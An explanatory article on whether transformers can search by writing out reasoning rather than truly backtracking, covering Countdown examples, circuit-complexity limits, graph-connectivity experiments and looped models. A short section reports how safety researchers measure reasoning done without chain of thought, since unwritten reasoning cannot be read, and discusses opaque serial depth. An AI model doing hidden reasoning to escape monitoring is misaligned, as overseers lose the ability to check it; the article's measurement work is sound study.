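# Can transformers search by writing out their reasoning, and does that replace real backtracking?

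## What is backtracking, and what does a transformer do instead?

Backtracking is a search method in which a program builds a solution one choice at a time. When the choices so far cannot lead to a solution, the program undoes the latest one and tries the next alternative. Programmers have used the method since the 1950s for puzzles, logic problems and planning. Donald Knuth's *Dancing Links* (2000) describes one of the first experiments. In 1958 Dana Scott, a graduate student at Princeton, had a computer list every way of fitting the twelve five-square tiles called pentominoes onto a chessboard with its four centre squares left empty.

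A transformer is the type of neural network inside today's large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It produces text in small pieces, from left to right, and has no operation for taking a piece back. Even so, reasoning models, which became prominent with OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, produce something that looks much like backtracking. They write a long passage of working before they answer, in which they often propose an approach, find a fault in it, drop it and start on another. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards working that ends in a correct answer.

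### Reaching 13 from 2, 3 and 7

In the number game Countdown, players add, subtract, multiply and divide a set of numbers to reach a target. A small example is making 13 from 2, 3 and 7, using each number once and keeping every intermediate result a positive whole number. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to search for solutions to Countdown problems.

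A state is everything needed to continue from a given point. In this puzzle, it is the list of numbers still available. The list starts as 2, 3 and 7, and becomes 5 and 7 after adding 2 and 3. Each move replaces two numbers with one, so every attempt ends after two moves. The search tree has the starting state at its root and a branch from each state for every possible move. The states at the bottom are single numbers, and the program checks whether each is 13.

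Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before it tries another. Suppose the program begins with 2 + 3 = 5. That leaves 5 and 7, which can make only 12, 2 or 35. The program goes back to 2, 3 and 7 and tries 3 − 2 = 1, but 1 and 7 can make only 8, 6 or 7. It goes back again, tries 2 × 3 = 6, and finds 6 + 7 = 13. Each return to an earlier state to take a different branch is a backtrack.

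The pairs "5, 7" and "1, 7" are dead ends, states from which no solution can be reached. Nothing in the pair "5, 7" itself shows that it is a dead end, so the program has to try the continuations or use a test that looks ahead. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) treats spotting a contradiction already visible in a state and predicting failure in a state that still looks sound as separate skills. Prediction needs lookahead, and the paper rates it as strictly harder.

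The tree here is small, but it grows fast. N numbers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair allows four operations. There are therefore at most 12 × 4 = 48 complete sequences of operations for three numbers, 1,152 for four, and 46,080 for five.

### What a search program stores

While the program tests 5 × 7, it needs to store only the path from the root to its current position ("2, 3, 7", then "5, 7") and a marker at each level for the moves it has already tried. Once it moves on to 3 − 2, it discards "5, 7".

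Knuth describes two ways of organising backtracking. The simple one stores a copy of every state on the current path in a stack, a pile where the program adds and removes items only at the top. Copying whole states can be slow, so many programs instead keep a single working state, change it at each choice and undo the change when they backtrack. Edsger Dijkstra's program for the queens puzzle, which asks for queens to be placed on a chessboard so that none attacks another, switched entries in its tables from true to false when it placed a queen and back to true when it removed it.

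Knuth's example is a table of 0s and 1s from which the program must pick rows so that every column contains exactly one 1. The program picks a row with 1s in columns A, D and G, which leaves two rows and four columns. Its next choice leaves column E with no 1s, so the branch fails. The program then undoes its deletions in reverse order, which restores the smaller table exactly. No other choice remains there, so it undoes the earlier choice too and tries the row with 1s in A and D, which leads to the solution.

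Exact backtracking of this kind carries three guarantees.

1. The return is exact. After a failed branch the program is in the same state as before it, except that it has ticked the branch off.
2. Memory grows with the depth of the search and not with the time it takes. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Uninformed Search Strategies*, gives the bound: on a path of k moves with at most b choices at each, no more than k(b − 1) alternatives are waiting. In one case of Scott's tile problem, Knuth's program visited 10,421 points of the tree, and its path was never more than eleven choices long.
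3. A search that runs to the end produces an answer or a proof that none exists. Change the target from 13 to 16, and the program will work through all nine possible first moves and everything below them without meeting a 16. That settles the matter.

The last guarantee holds only if the tree is finite, because a depth-first search can otherwise follow a loop forever. Any shortcut for skipping branches must also be sound, meaning that it rejects a partial solution only if every possible completion fails (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*). Even under these conditions, the search can still be slow, since in the worst case the program visits on the order of b^k states.

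### How a transformer produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each list with information from the tokens before it, weighting some more than others, and a further calculation then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the whole network again.

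Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, write this loop as a function. If π is the network's choice of next token, one step of generation is

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = (x₁, …, xₙ, π(x₁, …, xₙ)).

Each step adds one token, so a text of n tokens has n + k tokens after k steps. No step removes or changes earlier tokens. *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) says that a sampled token joins the context for everything that follows and "cannot be revised".

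This design limits the model in two ways. Each token passes through the same number of layers, however hard the next step is. The small transformer that Phua and colleagues trained on search problems has six layers. The model can also attend only to a limited stretch of text, its context window, which was 4,096 tokens for Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown model. They kept to puzzles with four numbers partly because a written search with five can run to 60,000 tokens.

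Chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer, lets a transformer do more sequential computation than its fixed number of layers allows in a single pass. If the model writes "2 + 3 = 5", the 5 becomes part of the input to every later step, and the next pass through the layers can start from it. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that the written tokens supply extra steps of computation and a lasting record, but that they also use up context, may be wrong, and may have no effect on later computation.

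### Why "let me try something else" restores nothing

Suppose a model writes out the search for 13 in the same order as the program.

| Point in the search | Path the program holds | Lines in the model's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| After the first move | 2, 3, 7 → 5, 7 | 2+3=5 |
| First branch has failed | 2, 3, 7 | 2+3=5, 5+7=12, 7−5=2, 5×7=35 |
| Second branch has failed | 2, 3, 7 | the four lines above, then 3−2=1, 1+7=8, 7−1=6, 1×7=7 |
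| Solution | 2, 3, 7 → 6, 7 → 13 | the eight lines above, then 2×3=6, 6+7=13 |

At the end, the program holds three states, while the transcript holds ten lines, eight of them failures. If the model writes "wait, let me try something else" after the fourth line, those words become the fifth line and the first four stay in the transcript.

The transcript does not lose anything either, which is the best argument for written search. The numbers 2, 3 and 7 are still at the top of the text, where attention can reach them. A model that writes "back to 2, 3 and 7" restores the earlier state in words, and if it copies the numbers correctly, the search can continue much as the program's would. The failed lines are also useful because they are the only record of which moves the model has tried. But the model predicts the copied numbers as it does any other tokens, so it can copy them incorrectly, and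 the old branch continues to influence what comes after it.

Phua and colleagues point out that the right choice between continuing and turning back depends only on the current state. Someone who reaches "6, 7" on the first try should do the same thing next as someone who reaches it after two failures. The program does, because it uses only the state. The model's input has eight extra lines after the two failures, and nothing in the architecture forces the model to give the same output in both cases.

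There is direct evidence that leaving a failed branch in the text makes a model less likely to solve the problem. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), researchers cut a failed branch out of partly finished traces from two models and let the models continue from the edited text. Accuracy rose by roughly 8 to 14%. Replacing the branch with a short summary also helped, but less.

Reported rates of backtracking depend on how it is measured. *The Value Axis* (2026) counted a trace as backtracking if it contained any of thirteen phrases, including "Wait", "Hmm", "Actually" and "Let me try again". On 455 questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, 1,584 of 4,550 traces met this criterion. Because the criterion is based on wording, it can include a trace that contains "Hmm" without abandoning anything, and could presumably miss one that switches approach without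 using any of the phrases.

Chain of thought also differs from backtracking in how it uses memory. Yang and colleagues call it "write-only" because finished work stays in the context whether or not anything later needs it. They wrote out searches for 3-SAT, the standard problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every three-part condition holds. With ten variables, the full text reached 13,804 tokens, while a version that discarded each branch on completion never needed more than 2,507. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length.

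### Four ways to spend computation on search

Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while answering, as opposed to during training. A system can use it to search in four ways, which differ mainly in where they store unfinished work.

Hariri and colleagues offer a helpful picture for three of them. Every text a model could write is a path through a tree that branches at each token. This tree is different from the puzzle's. When a trace tries 2 + 3, fails and turns to 3 − 2, it moves to another branch of the puzzle's tree but continues down the same path in the tree of texts.

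In the case described so far, the model writes one long trace and can recover from an early mistake only by correcting it later in that trace.

The system can instead draw many independent samples, then take a vote or keep one that passes a check. Keeping the best-scoring sample is called best-of-n. One sample can't use information from another's failures, but it also doesn't have those failures in its context. Qin and colleagues found that which of the two approaches works better with the same compute depends on the puzzle. If the check sometimes passes wrong answers, drawing more samples gives it more chances to do so.

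An outside program can also steer the model, as in Tree of Thoughts (2023), where the model suggests and scores steps and ordinary code decides which partial solution to extend. The code stores the partial solutions, so it can return to any of them exactly. The main weakness is then the scoring. The model's judgment that "6, 7" looks unpromising can be wrong, and if the program discards that state because of it, searching the remaining branches won't find 2 × 3 + 7. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) groups Tree of Thoughts with plain chain of thought as "sequential" methods. That grouping hides the difference that matters for backtracking, which is whether earlier states are stored in the model's text or in a program's memory.

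A transformer can also repeat computation inside the network without writing anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn-0125, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that sends its hidden state (its internal lists of numbers) through the same four layers repeatedly. They ran 30 passes on each of 260 four-choice questions and recorded the model's preferred answer after every pass. Asked what starfish are classified as, it first favoured "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm". In 32% of cases it held one answer for at least three passes and later settled on another. Those cases had 34% higher accuracy than the rest. Cui and Ye credit the revision itself, but a comparison between different cases cannot rule out other causes. They call the switches backtracking, but the model does not return to an earlier state as a search program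 does, because each pass overwrites the hidden state. The study also tested only one fairly small model, on multiple-choice questions.

Written search raises two questions. The first is whether a model can search at all, which requires that the lines of its trace be legal moves from real states, that it go on to untried branches instead of circling, and that its answer depend on this search. The second is whether that search can replace backtracking, which would require returning reliably to earlier states, staying within a limited memory, and covering the tree thoroughly enough that "there is no solution" can be trusted. A model could do well on solvable puzzles, where finding one good branch is enough, and still be unreliable on puzzles that have no solution.

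## How much search can a transformer do without writing anything down?

In a single pass through its layers, a transformer can examine many possibilities at once, but it can take only a limited number of steps in sequence. In the puzzle of making 13 from 2, 3 and 7, the nine possible first moves do not depend on each other, so one layer could in principle compute all nine results in parallel. The second moves depend on the first, so no layer can combine 5 with 7 until an earlier layer has added 2 and 3 to get 5. A puzzle with more numbers requires more steps in sequence, but the network has the same number of layers for every puzzle.

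### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates without loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which counts the steps that must follow one another. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of NOT, AND, OR and majority gates can solve with a depth that stays the same however long the input gets. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the length of the input, and each gate may take any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, so it can be used for counting.

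Attention computes weighted averages over all the earlier tokens, and gates that count can compute an average in a fixed number of steps. A constant-depth circuit can therefore simulate one layer, and a fixed number of stacked layers still needs only constant depth. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs. Without chain of thought, transformers whose numbers have on the order of log n bits, for an input of length n, can solve only problems in TC0. If the length of their internal vectors can also grow polynomially with n, they can solve every problem in TC0.

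TC0 includes adding, multiplying and sorting long lists of numbers, but theorists believe it leaves out most problems that call for search. One of these is connectivity, the question of whether a path leads from A to B in a network. When the links run both ways, connectivity is among the hardest problems in LOGSPACE, the class of problems a program can solve with a working memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's size. If connectivity were in TC0, the two classes would be the same. 3-SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, which is thought to be much larger than LOGSPACE, so it would be even more surprising if 3-SAT were in TC0. Nobody has proved that either problem lies outside TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is even open whether TC0 contains every problem a program can solve in polynomial time.

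These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they do not rule out a transformer that solves every 9-by-9 Sudoku in one pass. For any fixed puzzle size, a large enough circuit exists, even if it is just a giant table of answers. Finding out how much a particular network can do requires experiments.

### Path merging

Connectivity is a good test case because it is a very simple form of search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on it from scratch. Each example listed the one-way links (edges) of a graph in random order and named a start and a goal. The model had to output the next point (vertex) on a path from start to goal. The same task can be put in words, with the model given rules such as "if Alice is a mammal, Alice is warm-blooded" and asked for the first step in a proof that Alice can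 shiver. The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps the model must search ahead to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

How well the models searched depended on their training data. Randomly drawn graphs mostly need a lookahead of one or two, and a model trained on them did poorly on anything longer. When the researchers spread the lookaheads evenly and removed statistical clues to the answer, a six-layer model became nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 vertices. A model trained on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

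To find out how the trained models did it, the researchers changed attention weights and parts of the input one at a time, noted which changes affected the answer, and rebuilt the computation from the parts that mattered. They found an algorithm they call path merging. Each vertex has a record of the vertices reachable from it, and each layer merges records.

Suppose the edges form a chain from vertex 1 to vertex 9. At first, each vertex's record reaches one edge forward, so vertex 1 has 2 and vertex 2 has 3. In the next layer, vertex 1 copies the record of vertex 2 and gains 3, while vertex 3 similarly gains 5. In the layer after that, vertex 1 copies from vertex 3 and gains 5, and one layer later it copies from vertex 5 and gains 9. Three rounds of merging cover eight edges, and each further round can double the distance.

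The method found path merging in almost all the examples it examined from trained models and did not find it in an untrained one. The merges were often smaller than they could have been, which explains why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed at lookaheads of 15 and more.

This search needs no backtracking, because the network extends every vertex's record at the same time instead of following one branch that might reach a dead end. However, it must keep a record for every vertex. That is feasible when the prompt lists a few dozen vertices, but in Countdown the vertices are the states of the puzzle, whose number grows fast, and the prompt gives only the first one.

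Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points at each graph size. Even with the whole graph in the prompt, the chance that training succeeded fell to nearly zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of 31 vertices, they found no relation between a model's size and how much training it needed to reach the solution.

Writing out intermediate steps helped only partly. In one version, the model saw the start of a written depth-first search and had to give the next vertex, which sometimes meant finding the right earlier vertex to return to. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, so the written steps removed the need for more layers. Learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples but more total computation. A version that split each step in two, first choosing a visited vertex and then extending it, showed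 the same pattern.

Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers will not learn to search through standard training. This extrapolates a long way from networks far smaller than any commercial model, and they acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently. Their results do show that a network can have enough layers for a search algorithm and still fail to learn it.

### Exactly how far L layers reach

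Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, give an exact formula for the link between layers and distance. The model must determine whether a path joins each pair of vertices in a graph with two-way edges. The input is a table A with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins i and j, or if i and j are the same vertex. When k copies of A are multiplied together, the entry for i and j in the result, Aᵏ, is above zero exactly when a path of at most k edges joins them.

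Attention can do this multiplication. If h is the table of current records, an attention step with the simplest weights computes, up to scaling,

(h hᵀ) h.

The product in brackets compares every pair of records and is positive wherever two overlap. If each record reaches r edges, two overlapping records belong to vertices at most 2r apart. The last factor then copies the matching record, which reaches r edges further. Each layer therefore triples the reach, from 1 edge to 3, then 9, then 27.

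The diameter of a graph is the longest shortest path between any two connected vertices. Ye and colleagues prove that L layers can answer correctly on every graph with a diameter of up to 3ᴸ, which is 27 for three layers. They also prove that any model without negative weights fails on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1. The proofs cover a simplified transformer in which each layer adds its output to the records as new columns, doubling their width. In experiments, the two-layer version was more than 99% accurate on pairs of vertices up to 9 edges apart, and the three-layer version on pairs up to 27 edges apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. An ordinary two-layer transformer had the same limit of 9.

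A model that can represent the algorithm may still not learn it. Ye and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on random graphs with 20 vertices. It scored almost perfectly on new random graphs but close to zero on graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains, although no path in these is longer than nine edges. The model had learned to guess that two vertices are connected if both have many edges, which is usually right on random graphs.

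The cause was the training data, in which some random graphs contained connected pairs more than nine edges apart. The algorithm cannot reach these pairs in two layers, but the shortcut often gets them right, so training strengthened the shortcut. When the researchers removed every graph with a diameter above nine, the same architecture also solved the two-chain graphs. Leaving in a small share of the larger graphs did no harm, but a cutoff that was too low did. A one-layer model, which can reach three edges, did not learn to cover three when its training graphs had diameters of at most two.

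The formula also suggests that depth seldom limits a large model on this task, since ten layers would reach 59,049 edges. Width and training are more likely to be the limits.

### Grids and chains

In the experiments so far, the prompt contained the graph. A language model also has to reason over facts that appeared one at a time in its training data. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025) tests this case with four-layer models that were given only two vertex names and had to predict whether the first leads to the second. The models learned the graph from the answers for other pairs.

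Accuracy on new pairs was nearly perfect on a two-dimensional grid of 100 vertices with edges running only up and to the right. On 100 vertices arranged in ten separate chains, it stayed at about 80%, and widening the model's vertex representations from 32 numbers to 1,024 did not help. Lengthening the ten chains to a total of 200 vertices or more brought accuracy close to 100%.

On a grid, a model can replace search with a shortcut that is always correct. If it gives each vertex two coordinates, a path exists from one vertex to another exactly when neither coordinate decreases. The same comparison works for any number of chains. If each chain has m vertices, the vertex at position p on chain c can have the coordinates cm + p and p − cm. So Roy and Saparov's suggestion that chains are harder because they lack such a simple layout cannot be the full explanation. Their other explanation, that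 short chains supply too few connected pairs to learn from, better fits the improvement with longer chains.

A correct answer to a search question is weak evidence that the model searched. The successful models in this experiment probably compared positions on a learned map instead.

### Frontier models that must answer at once

Researchers measure what commercial models can do without writing by forbidding any chain of thought. The no-chain-of-thought time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which a model has a 50% success rate under this rule. Safety researchers track it because nobody can read reasoning that a model does not write.

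The time horizon without chain of thought rose sharply in 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, puts GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for Astra on mathematics alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites the institute's tests as suggesting a roughly tenfold increase.

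The figure for Astra depends heavily on assumptions. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, which left too few hard sets to show where it starts to fail. A direct fit to the short-answer tasks gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten hypothetical sets of tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets that Astra had mastered gave 9 minutes. One commenter objected that there was no reason in the data to expect Astra to fail every task of a few hours, and that no single horizon describes a model with such uneven skills.

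The scores on individual tasks say more about search.

| Task, answered with no chain of thought | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| KenKen (number grid with arithmetic clues) | 3% | 15% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Tower of London (moving pieces to match a target) | 37% | 70% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Lookup through a chain of up to ten links | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |

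Astra followed a single chain of links without error, but it failed most of the Sudoku and KenKen questions, which usually require trying a value and seeing whether it leads to a contradiction. Its time horizon on KenKen alone was about 15 seconds. Astra solved most of the chess puzzles, which also involve looking ahead, but strong players recognise many such positions without much calculation, and a model may do the same.

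A model can also follow only so many links when it must recall each one from memory. In September 2026, Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, asked about Belgrade's airport, which is named after an inventor. The model had to count the letters in the inventor's surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, Astra fell to 70%. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra fell to 20%. Subramani puts the limit at four or five steps for Astra and two or three for Sol, and thinks that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes. The test was small, with 24 prompts and at least 20 attempts at each.

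Extra tokens also help, even when they are unrelated to the problem, because they give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points.

### Models that loop

Unlike earlier OpenAI models, Astra sends its hidden state through some layers more than once before it produces a token. Raschka, a writer on machine learning, says this adds hidden computation just as extra ordinary layers would. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much unwritten step-by-step computation an architecture permits. OpenAI says Astra does not permit much more than older models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*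 that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Subramani suspects that looping helps more than the depth figure implies, because each round gives the model another chance to recall facts stored in its early layers. Nobody outside OpenAI can test this by comparing Astra with an otherwise identical model that does not loop.

Looping lifts the TC0 limit only if the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem. A looped transformer can then, in theory, run general algorithms. With a fixed number of rounds, it is just a deeper network of constant depth.

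The most direct look at search inside such a model is Cui and Ye's February 2026 study of Huginn-0125. They could read off the model's preferred answer after every round because its developers had trained it to stop at varying points. They counted 32% of cases as backtracking, which required the model to switch to a second option that led for at least three rounds in a row and was the final answer. Of these switches, 52% ended on the right answer.

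In 72% of the switches, the model dropped the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, such as "fish" for a question about starfish. That is well above the 25% chance rate that Cui and Ye use, and also well above a third, which is the fairer baseline because their breakdown covers only the three wrong options.

Their best evidence comes from changing the options while keeping the question the same. The model's preferences took 54% more rounds to settle when the wrong answers were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When none of the four options was right, the preferences stayed spread out through all 30 rounds. So the model's computation does respond to how hard the options are to tell apart.

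This is still some way from search, because the prompt in a multiple-choice test supplies every candidate. The model only has to rank four given answers, without producing a new state, checking whether a move is legal or keeping track of what it has tried. If resemblance between words dominates the early rounds and recalled facts gain weight later, the lead would pass from "fish" to "echinoderm" without the model exploring anything, yet the switch would count as backtracking. A puzzle such as Countdown could distinguish this from search, because its intermediate states do not appear in the prompt. It would be evidence of search if a hidden state encoded "5, 7" in one round and "6, 7" in a later one, and the answer changed when researchers altered those states.

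## What does writing down intermediate steps add, in theory?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. To measure how much a chain of thought adds to them, theorists ask whether the transformer can use the tokens it writes as the working memory of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer.

A Turing machine has a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step it looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a table of rules. The table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head, and the next state. Turing machines are slow, but they can carry out any calculation that a computer program can.

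Time is the number of steps the machine takes, and space is the number of cells it uses. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a machine can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. 3-SAT belongs to NP because checking a list of true and false values takes only one pass over the conditions, although finding a list that satisfies them all may take far longer. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most theorists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

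### Running a program by writing down its steps

A program can try every setting of a row of yes/no choices by counting in binary, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A Turing machine that does this needs one cell per choice and a marker in cell 0 to show where the tape begins. It has two states, "add" and "return", and starts in "add" with its head over cell 1. In "add", if the cell holds a 1, it changes it to 0 and moves right; if the cell holds a 0, it changes it to 1, moves left and switches to "return". In "return", it moves left without changing anything until it reaches the marker, then moves right and switches back to "add". With two choices, both starting at 0, the run begins like this.

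| Step | Cell under the head | Symbol there | Symbol written, move, next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, left, return |
| 2 | 0 | marker | marker, right, add |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0, right, add |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1, left, return |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0, left, return |
| 6 | 0 | marker | marker, right, add |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1, left, return |

After step 7 both cells hold 1, and the machine has gone through all four settings.

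Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can reproduce any such run with one token per step. Each token holds what the last column shows, so the transcript lists the changes to the tape but not its full contents. To write the token for step 7, the network has to work out what is on the tape from the six tokens before it.

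1. It finds the head. The moves so far are left, right, right, left, left and right, which cancel out, so the head is back over cell 1.
2. It finds the latest write to that cell. The head was over cell 1 at steps 1, 3 and 5, and at step 5 the machine wrote 0 there. If the head had never been there before, the cell would still hold its original symbol.
3. It applies the rule for the state "add" and the symbol 0, which gives "1, left, return".

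Attention does the first two jobs, and the calculation that follows it in each layer does the third. The number of layers stays the same as the record grows.

Attention computes averages rather than sums, so at token i the network obtains the head's position h as h/i, and the same cell looks different at different points in the text. Merrill and Sabharwal get round this with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a list of numbers to a fixed length. The network builds the list (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i), and rescaling cancels i, so the result depends only on h. The dot product of two rescaled lists is 1 exactly when the two positions are equal, which lets attention match different visits to the same cell.

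For an input of length n and a trace of t tokens, the proof assumes that the network's numbers have on the order of log(n + t) bits, just enough to tell positions apart. It uses an idealised form of attention, in which each head divides its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest. It also assumes that a token cannot attend to itself and that the network can normalise a selected part of its internal list. Later work, which Kolaitis and Sengupta survey, proved that transformers with the smoother attention of real models can also simulate any Turing machine.

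In this construction the machine's rules are built into the weights, so a different program needs a different network. In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) put the program in the prompt instead, as a list of simple instructions such as "move tape A left" or "if the cell holds 0, jump to line 5". A single transformer of fixed size can then compute every computable function, given the right prompt. Running a program that takes t steps requires on the order of t log t tokens. In principle, one model could read the description of a backtracking program and run it by writing out the steps.

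### How the number of written steps matters

If a Turing machine solves a problem in t steps, a transformer can solve it with about t written tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved limits on what a transformer can do with t tokens by showing how an ordinary machine can simulate it. The machine stores the text and, for each new token, rereads everything before it. For an input of length n, this takes space on the order of t + log n and time on the order of n² + t², ignoring logarithmic factors. These limits do not depend on the idealised attention.

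| Written steps on an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0, the class of constant-depth circuits that can count |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Everything a Turing machine can solve in linear time, and nothing that needs more than linear space |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

For logarithmic traces, Merrill and Sabharwal proved only that the problems transformers can solve stay within logarithmic space. The tighter limit in the table comes from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey. There are only polynomially many possible traces of about log n tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a constant-depth circuit can test them all in parallel and keep the one the transformer would have written.

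With a linear number of steps, a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, which reads its input once from left to right and remembers only its current state. If theorists are right that constant-depth circuits cannot simulate all of these machines, a transformer that writes a linear number of steps can solve strictly more problems than one that writes none. Deciding whether one node can be reached from another in a network with one-way links is probably impossible in a single pass, but takes at most a quadratic number of steps. This bound is quadratic because it comes from simulating a Turing machine, which has to move its head back and forth along the tape. On an ordinary computer, depth-first search solves the problem in linear time.

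### Problems that need a long trace

Showing that a problem needs a long trace is harder, because attention can read the whole input at once. For example, without any trace, a single attention head can check whether a row of bits contains a 0.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that, in the worst case, four problems need reasoning traces at least proportional in length to the size of the problem. They assumed that each attention head puts all its weight on a single token. For each problem, they also described a trace of near-minimum length.

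| Problem | A trace that works | Its length, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Parity: is the number of 1s among n bits odd or even? | The parity so far, after each bit | n |
| Product of two binary numbers with n digits | Fast multiplication with a Fourier transform | n log n |
| Median of n numbers | The smaller half of the numbers, in order | n/2 |
| Reachability: does a path lead from one vertex to another? | Breadth-first search | Number of edges × digits in a vertex's name |

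The argument is easiest to follow for parity. Suppose the trace is much shorter than the input. Setting some of the input bits to suitable values steers the attention heads so that every internal list of numbers depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with the input. With H heads and L layers, a trace of T tokens then depends on at most about c × H × L × T of those bits. Setting these as well fixes every token of the trace and the answer. If T is small enough, some bits are still free, and flipping any one of them changes the true parity but not the transformer's answer, so the transformer is wrong on some input.

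Small transformers that Amiri and colleagues trained with ordinary attention behaved much as the theory predicts. On parity with up to 500 bits, they succeeded when the trace included at least about a third of the running parities. On reachability in graphs of up to 35 vertices, models with the breadth-first trace were nearly perfect, while models without a trace beat chance only on graphs of five vertices. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, also wrote traces that grew at least linearly with input size on parity, multiplication and the median. When R1 computed parity, it copied out every bit and counted the 1s.

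Filler, such as the numbers that raised GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score, does not replace these steps because it carries no result from one step to the next. Under the same assumption about attention, a transformer that writes only repeated dots would need a number of dots that grows faster than any polynomial in n to compute the parity of n bits.

The lower bounds do not carry over directly to real models. Ordinary attention can average over many tokens, and parity lies in TC0, so weights exist that compute it without any trace. But training rarely finds these weights for long inputs. Drawing on earlier work on sensitivity, Amiri and colleagues explain that the weights have to be tuned very precisely when changing any one bit can flip the answer. They leave open whether a more realistic model of attention would allow much shorter traces that training can also find.

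The most useful result for search would be a proof that 3-SAT needs traces much longer than its input, but present methods cannot produce one. A transformer can follow a Turing machine step for step, so a proof that 3-SAT needs, say, quadratically long traces would also prove that Turing machines need quadratic time for it. Such bounds have been extremely hard to prove for machines with several tapes, even for the hardest problems in NP. Theorists therefore expect written search to need very long traces on these problems because they believe that P and NP differ, not because of any theorem about transformers.

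### How much of the text has to stay in view

In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the latest write to a cell can be anywhere in the record, so the context window has to hold the entire record. The record grows with the machine's running time, although many computations use far less space than time. For example, the two-choice counter above needs only three cells however long it runs.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that the window needs to grow only with space. They consider transformers whose size and numerical precision stay fixed and whose next token depends only on the last s(n) tokens, with no limit on how many tokens the model writes. For any s(n) of at least n, and ignoring constant factors,

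WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)].

The left side is the set of problems such a transformer can solve, and the right side is the set that a Turing machine can solve with s(n) cells.

For one half of the proof, a Turing machine can imitate the transformer by keeping the last s(n) tokens on its tape. For the other half, Li and Wang show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by treating its window as a queue, in which each new token joins at one end while the oldest drops off the other. To preserve the tape's contents, the model reads the symbol that is about to leave the window and writes it again as the newest token, changing it if the machine's rules call for that. One layer with one attention head is enough for this.

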